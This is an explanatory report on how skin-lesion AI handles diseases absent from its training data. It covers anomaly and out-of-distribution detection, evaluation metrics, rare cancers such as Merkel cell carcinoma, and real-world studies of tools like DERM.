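# Unsupervised anomaly detection in skin-lesion screening: flagging diseases the AI was never trained on

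## Skin-lesion AI and the diseases missing from its training

Unsupervised anomaly detection in skin-lesion screening picks out images that do not resemble the lesions in a model's training data. Engineers train the model only on images of familiar lesions, such as ordinary moles. The model then gives each new image an anomaly score, which should be higher the less the image resembles the familiar ones, and a clinician examines the lesions with high scores. The training is called "unsupervised" because nobody has to supply labelled examples of the diseases that the detector should catch.

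Most skin-lesion AI consists of classifiers, which are neural networks trained on thousands of photographs, each labeled with a diagnosis. Given a new photograph, a classifier can output only one of the diagnoses it was trained on, but patients have many more conditions than any training set contains. In this report, an unseen disease is a condition with no images in a system's training data, and a familiar lesion is one of a type that the training data includes.

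### The photographs and the seven diagnoses

Clinicians take dermoscopic images by holding a dermatoscope, a magnifying device with special lighting, against the skin, often with a layer of gel in between. The images show structures below the surface that the unaided eye misses. An ordinary clinical photograph needs only a camera. In *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2019) built a classifier at Google from pictures that medical assistants and nurses took with point-and-shoot cameras and iPads, in widely varying lighting and against many different backgrounds. Few clinics outside dermatology have a dermatoscope, so these are the kind of photographs most patients could send in.

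Dermoscopic images are well lit and magnified, with little background. Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) argue in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* that this makes unfamiliar inputs relatively easy to spot. An anomaly detector that works well on dermoscopic images may therefore not work as well on snapshots.

Much of the research on dermoscopic images relies on HAM10000, a dataset of 10,015 images covering seven diagnoses. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler gathered the images from a hospital department in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia (*The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, 2018). The dataset was also the training set for the 2018 classification challenge of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), so "HAM10000" and "ISIC 2018" often refer to the same images.

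| Diagnosis | Images | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Melanocytic nevus | 6,705 | An ordinary benign mole |
| Melanoma | 1,113 | The deadliest type of skin cancer; surgery can cure it early |
| Benign keratosis | 1,099 | A group that includes "senile warts" and sun spots |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 514 | A common cancer that rarely spreads but destroys tissue if untreated |
| Actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease | 327 | Non-invasive forms of squamous cell carcinoma, which may become invasive |
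| Vascular lesion | 142 | Angiomas, other blood-vessel lesions and bleeding in the skin |
| Dermatofibroma | 115 | A benign growth or a reaction to slight injury |

The dataset has 58 nevus images for every dermatofibroma image. A program that always answered "nevus" would be right on 67% of the images but would miss every melanoma, so *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification* warns against judging an algorithm on this dataset by overall accuracy alone.

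Tschandl and colleagues report that the seven diagnoses cover more than 95% of the pigmented lesions at their two sites. The important word is "pigmented". They left out lesions with no pigment at all, which are more diverse, as well as lesions under the nails and on mucous membranes. Invasive squamous cell carcinoma, which usually lacks pigment, therefore has no place among the seven. A melanoma without pigment is an odder case: the classifier has the right name available, but its training images contained nothing of that appearance. (The organisers of the ISIC 2019 challenge put an "unknown" class into the test images that was absent from the training set, as Gessert, Nielsen and colleagues (2020) describe in *Skin lesion classification using ensembles of multi-resolution EfficientNets with meta data*.)

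### How a classifier can be confident about a disease outside its list

A typical classifier ends with a calculation called the softmax. The network first computes one raw score for each known disease. The softmax then raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p(disease) = e^(score for that disease) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all known diseases

The probabilities add up to 100% by construction, whatever the photograph shows.

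A classifier whose only possible answers are nevus, melanoma and benign keratosis cannot assign any probability to squamous cell carcinoma. If a photograph of an invasive squamous cell carcinoma produces raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 for those three answers, raising *e* to each score gives 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 58.3. Dividing each value by the sum gives an output of 93.6% nevus, 4.7% melanoma and 1.7% benign keratosis.

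Now suppose the photograph had matched all three diseases much more poorly, with raw scores of −1, −4 and −5. The powers of *e* shrink to 0.37, 0.018 and 0.007, but their sum shrinks in the same proportion, so the output is again 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The output depends only on the differences between the scores, so whatever information the raw scores held about how well the image fits *any* known disease is lost.

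An unfamiliar lesion can also produce three equal scores, giving an output of 33.3% for each disease. A clinician could not tell from this output whether the lesion is a borderline case among the three diseases or something else.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, connect the problem to the closed-world assumption that the images a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training images. When this assumption fails, a classifier can assign an unknown class to a known category with high confidence. According to Roy and colleagues, the highest softmax probability is a common baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs, on the assumption that ordinary training leaves a network less confident about them. Networks are often somewhat less confident about such inputs, but the softmax formula doesn't guarantee this.

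### Anomaly detection and out-of-distribution detection

Anomaly detection starts from the normal set, the images that define what the detector should expect, rather than from a list of diseases. *MedIAnomaly* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of thirty methods on medical images, defines the goal as learning, from normal images alone, a scoring function A such that A(normal image) < A(abnormal image) for every such pair. No real detector achieves this, and most of the research concerns how often detectors fail.

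Cai and colleagues argue for unsupervised anomaly detection because pictures of normal cases are plentiful, while nobody can collect enough pictures of every rare disease to train an ordinary classifier. They note that more than 7,000 rare diseases affect over 30 million people in the United States, but each affects fewer than 200,000.

In *Anomaly Detection for Skin Disease Images Using Variational Autoencoder*, Lu and Xu (2018) trained a model only on the nevi in the ISIC 2018 images and checked whether the six other diagnoses received higher anomaly scores. Melanoma is an unseen disease for this model, but not for a classifier trained on all seven diagnoses. Whether a disease is unseen depends on the training set, so even a common disease can be unseen.

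Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the broader task of spotting inputs unlike the training data. Yang and colleagues distinguish it from anomaly detection, which treats all normal images as one group, whereas OOD detection usually starts from several known classes and must still classify them correctly. An OOD detector can therefore use a trained classifier, including its outputs and internal features, but the training images must have diagnoses. Researchers do not strictly separate the two terms, and many methods appear under both.

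#### New diseases, new cameras and ink marks

Semantic shift occurs when an image shows a new class, such as a disease absent from the training data. Under covariate shift, the image changes but the possible diagnoses do not, as with a new camera or a surgeon's ink mark beside a mole. If x is the image and y is the diagnosis, covariate shift changes p(x), the distribution of images, but not p(y|x), the probability of each diagnosis given the image. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) searched ISIC images by hand for ink annotations and colour charts, and treated both as covariate shift.

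Researchers disagree on whether a detector should flag an image because of something like an ink mark. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark on everyday photographs, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) think a good system should still recognise a dog in a blurry picture. In *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical benchmarks, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view for their field. Privacy rules often keep medical training sets small, so a classifier may not cope with images from a new device. Detecting the change can then be more useful than hoping the classifier is robust.

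In skin screening, whether an ink mark beside a harmless nevus should be flagged depends on the flag's purpose. The flag is a false alarm if it is meant to identify possible diseases outside the training data, but it may be justified if it is meant to warn against relying on the classifier for that image. A single anomaly score does not distinguish between these two meanings.

#### Near-OOD and far-OOD

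Near-out-of-distribution (near-OOD) inputs differ subtly from the training data, such as images of another skin disease given to a skin-lesion system. Far-OOD inputs, such as a photograph of a chair, differ plainly. Gutbrod and colleagues give a parallel example of a classifier that uses brain MRI scans to separate healthy people from people with Alzheimer's disease. For this classifier, scans with stroke lesions are near-OOD, scans of the heart or abdomen are far-OOD, and the same kind of brain scans from a different MRI machine show covariate shift.

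Papers differ on where near-OOD ends and far-OOD begins. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the everyday-photograph benchmark, defines near-OOD as semantic shift alone and far-OOD as semantic shift with an obvious change of style. In the later version, Zhang and colleagues sort some datasets by how badly existing detectors do on them, which is convenient but makes "near-OOD is harder" true by definition. Roy and colleagues complain that most earlier work on skin images dealt with the easy cases, meaning pictures that were of poor quality or showed something other than skin. A high score on those pictures is weak evidence that a detector can find a skin disease it wasn't trained on.

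### Measuring a detector with ten images

Suppose a detector scores five familiar nevi and five lesions with unseen diseases, and the ten images line up like this:

| Anomaly score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | nevus | nevus | nevus | nevus | unseen | unseen | unseen | unseen | nevus | unseen |

The detector has done well apart from one odd-looking nevus with a score of 9.

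The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal image. With five nevi as the normal images and five lesions from unseen diseases as the anomalies, there are 25 pairs. One unusual nevus scores higher than four of the unseen lesions, and the other 21 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.0. The AUROC covers all thresholds, which makes it useful for comparing methods, but a clinic has to pick one threshold and accept the errors it produces.

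The FPR at 95% TPR is the false positive rate (FPR) at the threshold where the true positive rate (TPR), the share of positives detected, reaches 95%. With only five positives, this means detecting all five. Papers differ on which images count as positives, and the choice can greatly change the result.

Zhang and colleagues count the unfamiliar images as positive. To catch all five unseen diseases, the detector must flag every score of 5 or more. This also flags one of the five nevi, so the FPR, the share of familiar lesions that a clinician would examine needlessly, is 20%.

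*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) and *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) count the familiar images as positive. The detector must now leave all five nevi unflagged, so it can flag only scores above 9. It therefore misses four of the five unseen diseases, and the FPR, which here is the share of unseen diseases left unflagged, is 80%.

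The same ten scores therefore give an FPR of 20% or 80%, depending on which images count as positive, so an FPR is nearly impossible to interpret unless that choice is stated. The AUROC is 0.84 either way, as long as the score's direction is reversed along with the labels. Gutbrod and colleagues mix the two conventions in one paper. They call the unfamiliar images positive, but compute the FPR at the point where the detector accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

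### The long tail of skin disease

The best figures on how often a classifier would meet a disease outside its training list come from the Google project. Liu and colleagues used adult cases from a teledermatology service, in which clinicians at 17 sites in two US states sent photographs and medical histories to dermatologists elsewhere. The dermatologists' diagnoses covered 421 conditions. Only 26 were common enough to train on, with at least 100 cases each in the development data, but those 26 represent roughly 80% of the skin cases in primary care. The researchers grouped the rest as "Other", which made up 22% of the 3,756 cases in their main validation set.

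Statisticians call this pattern, in which a few categories have many cases each and a great many have hardly any, a long tail. Roy and colleagues documented it in 14,427 cases from the same source, after removing those with more than one condition or primary diagnosis. The 26 common conditions averaged about 430 cases each. The other 199 averaged about 16, and some had only one case, which can be used to train a model or to test it but not both. Together, the 199 rare conditions accounted for 3,130 cases, more than a fifth of the total.

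Primary care clinicians had referred most of the cases used to calculate these shares, presumably because many were hard to diagnose, and panels of dermatologists made the reference diagnoses without biopsy results. At the two sites that supplied HAM10000's images, by contrast, fewer than 5% of pigmented lesions fell outside the seven classes. A clinic that photographs only pigmented moles will see diseases missing from the AI's training far less often than a service that accepts rashes, hair loss and nail problems.

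How common a skin condition is also does not reliably indicate how dangerous it is. Melanoma was a diagnosis in under 1% of Liu and colleagues' cases. When Roy and colleagues divided the rare conditions between training and testing for their own detector, they rated each condition's worst-case risk of complications if left untreated, and the ratings ranged from low to high.

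## What happens to patients when the disease is unfamiliar

A classifier will misdiagnose any disease it wasn't trained on, and the harm depends on which wrong diagnosis it gives. If it labels a rare cancer "melanoma", the patient still sees a dermatologist quickly, but if it labels the same cancer "nevus", the patient may go home with a growing tumour. It can also mistake a scar or a patch of eczema for a suspected cancer, which worries the patient and may lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

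NICE, which evaluates medical technologies for the National Health Service (NHS) in England, considers both risks in its guidance on AI skin tools. In *Safety considerations*, it says missed cancers are potentially the greater concern because a late diagnosis can worsen the outcome. It also warns that nobody has tested the tools on every type of skin cancer, so they could miss rare ones.

### Merkel cell carcinoma and amelanotic melanoma

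Merkel cell carcinoma is a rare and aggressive skin cancer that mostly affects older people. In North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state of 18 million people, doctors diagnosed 2,164 patients between 2008 and 2021, or about 155 a year. *Incidence and Relative Survival of Patients with Merkel Cell Carcinoma* gives annual age-adjusted rates of 5.2 per million men and 3.8 per million women. Five-year relative survival, which is the patients' survival divided by the survival expected in comparable people, was 59% for men and 71% for women. Patients were at especially high risk in the first two years after diagnosis.

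Merkel cell carcinoma usually appears as a firm, painless, red-purple lump. It often grows by more than a centimetre in under three months, according to the case report *Merkel Cell Carcinoma With Lymph Node Metastasis*. Doctors often confuse it with a cyst or a melanoma, according to the review *Therapeutic Approaches for Non-Melanoma Skin Cancer*.

Delay matters because the outlook depends largely on how far the cancer has spread by diagnosis. Merkel cell carcinoma reaches nearby lymph nodes in 40–50% of patients at some point, according to *Survival Outcomes in Lymph Node-Positive Merkel Cell Carcinoma (Stage III)*. Of the 899 Canadians in *Survival Outcomes in the Canadian Merkel Cell Carcinoma Population*, 58% had stage I or II disease at diagnosis, confined to the skin and the tissue around the tumour. Another 34% had stage III, with regional spread, and 8% had stage IV, with distant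 spread.

The NHS aims to diagnose or rule out cancer within 28 days of an urgent referral. Patients on the routine list may wait up to 12 months to see a dermatologist, according to a manufacturer's statement in NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). If a patient with Merkel cell carcinoma is moved from the urgent list to the routine one, the tumour could grow by several centimetres during that wait.

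Doctors use the acronym AEIOU to remember common features of Merkel cell carcinoma: asymptomatic, expanding rapidly, immunosuppression, older than 50, and ultraviolet exposure. About 89% of patients have at least three of these features, but a single photograph shows hardly any of them. A clinician can ask how fast the lump has grown and whether the patient takes drugs that suppress the immune system, while a classifier or anomaly detector that receives only the image lacks this information.

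Amelanotic melanoma has little or no pigment, so it lacks the brown or black colour that usually draws attention to melanoma. Like Merkel cell carcinoma, it tends to grow fast and needs early treatment. In *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023) cite evidence that average five-year melanoma survival improved by 20% after the UK set a two-week target for seeing a specialist. The comparison was with earlier patients, so other improvements in care may explain some of the gain.

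### A consumer app tested on 63 rare cancers

Lloyd Steele and colleagues in London tested a skin-cancer app on photographs of 28 Merkel cell carcinomas, 35 amelanotic melanomas and 53 benign lesions. Anyone could buy the app, which had European certification as a medical device. It was advertised as able to diagnose 95% of skin cancers, according to ecancer's *Study finds direct-to-consumer skin cancer detection apps are failing* (2021). The benign lesions were 28 seborrhoeic keratoses (harmless wart-like growths) and 25 haemangiomas (growths of blood vessels), according to HealthDay News (2021).

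The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | App said high risk | App said low risk |
|---|---|---|
| 63 cancers | 50 | 13 |
| 53 benign lesions | 33 | 20 |

The app caught 50 of 63 cancers (79.4% sensitivity) and correctly cleared 20 of 53 benign lesions (37.7% specificity). The 13 cancers it missed were five Merkel cell carcinomas and eight amelanotic melanomas. At the advertised 95% sensitivity, it would have missed about three.

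The app rated 50 of the 63 cancers "high risk", but much of that success came from how often it gave that answer. It also rated 62% of the benign lesions "high risk". Flagging 62% of all the images at random would have caught about 39 of the cancers.

Steele's test was small, and the researchers chose the images. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is 69.3% to 89.4%, so the app might miss about 10% to 30% of such cancers. The benign images included no ordinary moles, so specificity may be quite different for the lesions that most users photograph. The researchers measured the app's answers to photographs but did not follow patients who had relied on it.

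The researchers ran the same images through a second model, available only for research. It did not include Merkel cell carcinoma among its five most likely diagnoses for any of the 28 Merkel images, which suggests that it was not trained to recognize the disease. The consumer app's five Merkel misses are harder to explain, because the app may not have been trained on the disease or may have made ordinary mistakes on a rare one.

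### The unknown class in the ISIC 2019 challenge

The ISIC 2019 challenge tested many more systems, mostly on harmless conditions. Combalia, Codella and colleagues analysed the results in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (2022). The organisers gave entrants 25,331 dermoscopic training images from Vienna and Barcelona, covering eight diagnoses, with squamous cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis counted separately. The 8,238 test images added a ninth, unknown class, which contained scars, infections, benign growths, inflammatory diseases such as eczema and psoriasis, and normal variants such as patches of darker or paler skin.

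Entrants knew they had to recognise this unknown class. The best-performing team collected its own pictures of healthy skin, warts, cysts and other benign changes, and trained a model on them. Other teams let an eight-class model reject all eight diagnoses.

Some entrants used Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probabilities:

H = −sum of p × log₂(p) over all known diseases

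High entropy means that the classifier spreads its probability across several classes, so the image may belong to none of them. But a classifier can also give a high probability to the wrong class. In the previous section's hypothetical example, it labels a squamous cell carcinoma as 93.6% nevus. The entropy of that output is about 0.4 bits, compared with a maximum of about 1.6 for three diseases, so an entropy check would accept the image as a nevus.

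None of the methods reliably identified the unknown images. The top algorithm recognised only 1.6% of them, and the best 25 averaged 11%, no better than random guessing among nine classes. In a separate comparison on a subset of the test images, 18 dermatologists recognised 26% of the unknown class, while the algorithms as a whole recognised 6%. The dermatologists' score was also low, but they had only still images and could not question or examine a patient.

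The scoring may have discouraged entrants from trying harder to recognise unknown diseases. The organisers ranked algorithms by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for the nine classes. A team that ignored the unknown class could lose at most a ninth of the marks, while labelling a familiar lesion "unknown" lowered a team's score for that lesion's class. The three top-ranked algorithms recognised only about 1% of the unknown images, fewer than the average entrant did.

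The top 25 algorithms gave 47.1% of the unknown images a cancer diagnosis: 32.4% basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% melanoma and 6.9% squamous cell carcinoma. The errors varied with the condition:

| What the image showed | Called basal cell carcinoma | Called melanoma | Called squamous cell carcinoma | Called any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scar | 44% | 8% | 5% | 57% |
| Normal variant | 13% | 31% | 9% | 53% |
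| Inflammatory disease | 36% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 48% |
| Benign growth | 28% | 6% | 5% | 39% |
| Infectious disease | 12% | 7% | 11% | 30% |

Combalia and colleagues think colour explains many of the mistakes, since scars, inflamed skin and basal cell carcinomas are all pink. Dark patches of normal skin probably account for many false melanoma diagnoses. If doctors had followed the algorithms, nearly half of these patients might have had a biopsy.

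A little evidence about false alarms comes from real users. The Hospitalist reported on a study in which 3.9% of people with a consumer skin app sought care for benign lesions, compared with 2.6% of a control group. Confirmed melanoma rates did not differ significantly, at 0.26% for app users and 0.31% for the control group. The extra visits therefore did not noticeably increase the number of cancers found, although the study did not separately examine diseases the app was never trained on.

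Because the unknown class was mostly benign, the challenge cannot show how often an algorithm would call a dangerous unseen disease harmless. The results for melanomas without pigment give a better indication. The top 25 algorithms correctly identified 46% of these melanomas, compared with 71% of pigmented ones. They labeled another 27% as basal cell carcinoma and about 5% as squamous cell carcinoma, so more than three-quarters received some cancer label.

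The algorithms identified non-pigmented melanomas less reliably than pigmented ones, but labeled a smaller share of them benign (about 11%, compared with about 20%). They often mistook the pigmented melanomas for nevi. Labeling a melanoma as basal cell carcinoma could still delay treatment, because basal cell carcinoma rarely spreads and a clinic may treat it as less urgent.

### A classifier's confidence on two unseen keratoses

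If a classifier's confidence always dropped on diseases absent from its training data, a clinic could send the low-confidence images to a dermatologist. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) tested whether this happens. They trained a classifier to separate melanomas from nevi, and it matched or beat dermatologists on standard test images. They then ran it on 132 actinic keratoses and 1,518 seborrhoeic keratoses, two conditions it had not been trained on.

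The classifier was less confident about the keratoses than about nevi. But when it called a keratosis a melanoma, it was about as confident as it was on real melanomas, with no statistically significant difference for actinic (P = 0.754) or seborrhoeic keratoses (P = 0.480). This does not prove that the confidences were equal, particularly with only 132 actinic keratoses, but it gives a clinic no basis for using confidence to distinguish the unseen diseases from melanomas.

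Young and colleagues also trained versions with a "gambler's loss", which lets a model abstain when its estimated chance of error is high. These models abstained on the keratoses no more often than on melanomas. Adjusting the original classifier's confidence to match its accuracy did not solve the problem either. On images from a veterans' teledermatology service, which showed only melanomas and nevi, the adjusted confidence implied that 90.7% of the classifier's answers would be right, but 77.2% were.

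Neither keratosis is an invasive cancer, so a model that confidently labels either one melanoma raises a false alarm. The researchers worried more about false reassurance, where a model labels a dangerous disease benign with equal confidence because the disease was absent from its training data. Their experiment makes that plausible but did not include such a disease.

### Rare cancers in hospital use

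DERM, a tool from the London company Skin Analytics, assesses dermoscopic images of lesions that NHS family doctors have referred as possible cancers. It can classify a lesion as melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, intraepidermal carcinoma (an early form confined to the top layer of skin), actinic keratosis, atypical nevus or benign. It has no category for Merkel cell carcinoma. When DERM works without human review and classifies a lesion as benign, the patient leaves the urgent cancer pathway with advice on when to seek help again.

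DERM offers some protection against unfamiliar diseases because it reports the most dangerous diagnosis whose threshold the lesion crosses, even if a benign diagnosis is more likely. This rule probably helped with the rare cancers that Thomas and colleagues found at two English hospital trusts in 2021 and 2022. Of 8,571 lesions with a confirmed outcome, 19 were rare cancers such as sarcomas and lymphomas. DERM had no label for any of these diseases, but it labelled 16 of the lesions melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma, either of which sends the patient to a dermatologist.

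DERM called the other three benign. Two were deposits of melanoma beneath the skin with no change on the surface, and reviewers later decided these should never have gone to the software. The third was a marginal zone lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, which was visible on the skin. Three misses out of 19 is 16%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 38%.

Thomas and colleagues found no later cancer diagnosis for any lesion that DERM assessed and the service discharged in this period. Before July 2021, however, four lesions went through the service at the Birmingham trust twice and were found to be cancer the second time. Two were melanomas and two were basal cell carcinomas. DERM did not clear any of the four. On each visit, either DERM referred the lesion to a hospital dermatologist or staff excluded it from DERM's assessment. A dermatologist reviewed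 every case that DERM marked for discharge. Skin Analytics employees co-wrote the study. In a later *Response* to critics, the team accepted that losing track of some patients may have biased the data, but said this did not substantially weaken the results.

Hospital staff also keep many unfamiliar conditions away from the software by excluding rashes, eczema, infections, scarred or ulcerated lesions, and anything on the palms, soles or genitals. NICE estimates that about 25% of lesions are ineligible. These rules would have removed much of the ISIC 2019 unknown class, and an ulcerated Merkel cell carcinoma would go straight to a doctor. When patients use an app on their own phones, no staff check what they photograph.

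In the newest hospital study, the cancers that DERM missed were of familiar types. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at a hospital department in north-west England. Four lesions that DERM called benign were cancers, one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas, and human reviewers caught all four. DERM also labelled an invasive melanoma as actinic keratosis, though that patient still went to the clinic. Any cancer that both DERM and the reviewer thought benign would not appear in these figures, because nobody would have taken a biopsy.

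French researchers deliberately included rare and atypical tumours in a 2026 comparison of doctors with AI models. Many of the cancers that the newer models missed were on palms and soles, according to McNulty (2026) in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*.

Documented harm to patients is scarce, and none of these studies describes a patient whose cancer progressed because an AI tool had not been trained on the disease. This is somewhat reassuring about supervised hospital use, where people check the "benign" results, but it is weak evidence about use without a reviewer. NICE has allowed unreviewed use for a three-year trial period, provided that hospitals manage the risk of missed cancers.

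The problem would also be slow to show up in ordinary performance figures. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues at Skin Analytics, covers 150,854 patients up to November 2025. It reports that DERM caught about 97–98% of melanomas, squamous cell carcinomas and basal cell carcinomas, but gives no separate figure for rare cancers. If 30 of every 10,000 skin cancers were Merkel cell carcinomas and a tool missed all 30, its overall sensitivity would fall by at most 0.3 percentage points.

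## Deciding which images count as normal

An anomaly detector flags whatever differs from its normal set, so the choice of that set determines what a flag means. Researchers have used four kinds: nevi only, all the diagnoses a classifier was trained on, healthy skin without lesions, and the same patient's other moles. The table shows what a detector that works as intended would do with three lesions under each choice. The dermatofibroma is harmless, and the other two are cancers.

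| Normal set | Melanoma | Dermatofibroma | Merkel cell carcinoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevi only | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| All seven HAM10000 diagnoses | No flag | No flag | Flag |
| Healthy skin | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| The patient's other moles | Flag if it stands out | Flag if it stands out | Flag if it stands out |

### Nevi only

Most anomaly detection studies in dermatology use nevi (moles) as the normal set, according to *Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Skin Lesion Images* (Burgert, Dellen and colleagues, 2025). Lu and Xu did this with their autoencoder. With this choice, a flag means the lesion does not look like an ordinary mole. The data are easy to find, since most images in the HAM10000 dataset show nevi.

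The detector should flag all three example lesions, but the clinician cannot tell from the score which of them is harmless. Like a classifier or a doctor, the detector is most likely to miss a melanoma that looks like a nevus.

### All known diagnoses

The normal set can instead contain every disease that an accompanying classifier covers. A flag then means that the lesion fits none of the known diagnoses. A melanoma gets no flag because the classifier is supposed to recognise it, so if the classifier mislabels it as a nevus, the detector will not catch the error.

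Whether a detector should flag the dermatofibroma depends on which diagnoses count as normal. It is one of the seven diagnoses in HAM10000, but Roy and colleagues had too few cases to include it among their 26 common conditions, so their system should flag it. Merkel cell carcinoma is on neither list, but a detector could still miss it, because an unseen disease is more likely to resemble something in the normal set when that set includes many diseases. For example, a pink tumour may resemble a basal cell carcinoma even if it looks nothing like a nevus.

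This choice requires a diagnosis for every training image and enough images of each disease. Roy and colleagues trained on 8,854 cases of their common conditions. They also used labelled cases of rare conditions, which a pure anomaly detector would not use.

### Healthy skin

If the normal set consists of healthy skin, the detector should flag anything on the skin, including all three example lesions and every ordinary mole. It can find lesions and rashes in a photograph, but it cannot identify which moles need a biopsy.

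Burgert and colleagues counted an image as normal if it showed no visible signs of disease, such as lesions or redness. They made an exception for pigmented lesions because they were not looking for skin cancer, so a melanoma could count as healthy skin in their training set. They also left out hands, feet, faces and heads, whose appearance varies too much, and cropped out anything that wasn't skin.

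Their detectors gave low scores to scars and clothing imprints, which contrast little with the surrounding skin, and high scores to some healthy skin with strong shadows. The two detectors reached AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.93, but they could have separated many of the images by camera or lighting without learning much about disease. Of the 346 normal images, 335 came from two collections that supplied only 11 of the 190 abnormal ones.

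### The patient's other moles

Dermatologists call a mole that looks different from the patient's others an "ugly duckling". The French dermatologist J. J. Grob co-wrote an article on the idea in 1998, according to *Evolution of the Clinical, Dermoscopic and Pathologic Diagnosis of Melanoma*. The idea depends on each person's moles sharing a typical appearance, but there is no strict definition of how a mole must differ. An ugly duckling could be a pink lesion among brown ones or a large one among small ones.

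Comparing a lesion with the patient's other moles can also make it less worrying. *A protocol for annotation of total body photography for machine learning* (2024) points out that an atypical mole may be normal for someone who has many similar ones. A detector trained on other people's moles might flag dozens on that patient.

A red-purple Merkel cell carcinoma should stand out on a back covered with brown moles, and a dermatofibroma might too. The method will miss a melanoma that resembles the patient's other moles, and it has little to compare each lesion with if the patient has only a few. It needs a photograph of a large area of skin rather than a close-up, and it cannot find a tumour outside the photograph.

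### A detector trained on one patient's lesions

In *Can self-training identify suspicious ugly duckling lesions?*, Mohseni, Yap and colleagues (2021) built a detector that learns from one patient at a time. One neural network finds the lesions in a wide photograph, such as one of the patient's back, and a second separates each lesion from the surrounding skin. The team then trained a variational autoencoder on those lesions. This network compresses each image into a short list of numbers and tries to rebuild the image from them.

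The ugly duckling is in the training data, so the method depends on ordinary lesions outnumbering it. The network should learn to rebuild ordinary lesions well and the ugly duckling badly. Training took about two minutes per photograph. To cut this to a few seconds, the team trained a base model on 300 photographs and then briefly adjusted it to each new patient.

For the final ranking, the team measured how far each lesion's list of numbers lay from the average for that photograph. They flagged a lesion if its distance exceeded this threshold:

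threshold = mean distance + the smaller of (mean distance, standard deviation of the distances)

In one photograph of a back, the mean was 21.60 and the standard deviation was 17.03, so the threshold was 38.63. Seven lesions exceeded it. Because the threshold is relative, a patient with no suspicious moles will usually still have some flagged.

The researchers tested the detector on 75 photographs containing 4,628 lesions, each photograph showing 10 to 182. One dermatologist marked the ugly ducklings. The detector flagged 72.1% of them and did not flag 94.7% of the other lesions. The dermatologist had marked at least one ugly duckling in 53 of the photographs, and the detector ranked a marked lesion among its top three in 86.8% of those.

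Mohseni and colleagues also report an accuracy of 94.2%, but a system that flagged nothing would have been about 97.6% accurate, because the dermatologist marked so few lesions. The published figures imply roughly 80 correct flags and 240 false ones, so about one flag in four matched the dermatologist's choice.

The detector could not reliably find lesions smaller than about 1.5 mm. Removing the surrounding skin from the images reduced false flags from shadows, but it also removed useful clues, such as a scar from earlier surgery.

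In *Automatized self-supervised learning for skin lesion screening*, Useini, Tanadini-Lang and colleagues (2024) criticised relying on a single dermatologist and pretraining on other patients. They trained a new model from scratch for each patient, which took about 30 minutes. The training method, DINO, teaches a network to give similar descriptions to altered copies of the same image. They tested the approach on photographs of the backs of 11 high-risk patients, each with more than 100 nevi.

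Three dermatologists with over ten years' experience picked out suspicious lesions, and a lesion counted as suspicious if at least two of them picked it. On average, the model's ten highest-ranked lesions included 95% of these. Less experienced dermatologists found 62–66%, but they typically chose about four lesions per patient, so the model's list was more than twice as long as theirs.

After seeing the model's suggestions, the experts chose lesions that matched its top ten completely. This may reflect their trust in the model as much as its accuracy. Family doctors agreed with the experts slightly less often with the suggestions (51%) than without them (57%), but only two family doctors took part.

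Both studies measured agreement with dermatologists about which lesions look odd. Useini and colleagues had no melanomas confirmed under a microscope, and Mohseni and colleagues did not check their ugly ducklings against biopsies, so neither study shows how many cancers the method would find.

### Unfamiliar lesions and dangerous lesions

An anomaly score measures how unfamiliar a lesion is, and many unfamiliar lesions are harmless. A perfect detector that treats only nevi as normal would flag all 3,310 HAM10000 images that do not show nevi. About 41% of those images show benign lesions (keratoses, vascular lesions or dermatofibromas).

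The proportion of harmless lesions can be even higher when the normal set includes all the common diagnoses. Roy and colleagues' test set had 937 rare-condition cases, of which 577 were low risk, 296 medium and 64 high by the worst-case ratings they used. The conditions ranged from ingrown hairs to Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer. A perfect detector would flag all 937 cases but none of the melanomas, because melanoma was one of the 26 familiar conditions.

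Comparing a lesion with the patient's others helps, but an unusual lesion is not necessarily cancerous. The best evidence comes from a 2024 competition that Kurtansky, Gillis and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography*. The test data contained 370,704 lesions from 935 patients, including 342 cancers confirmed by pathology. The winning model learned from labelled cancers, so it was not an anomaly detector, but it also used comparisons such as a lesion's size relative to the patient's average.

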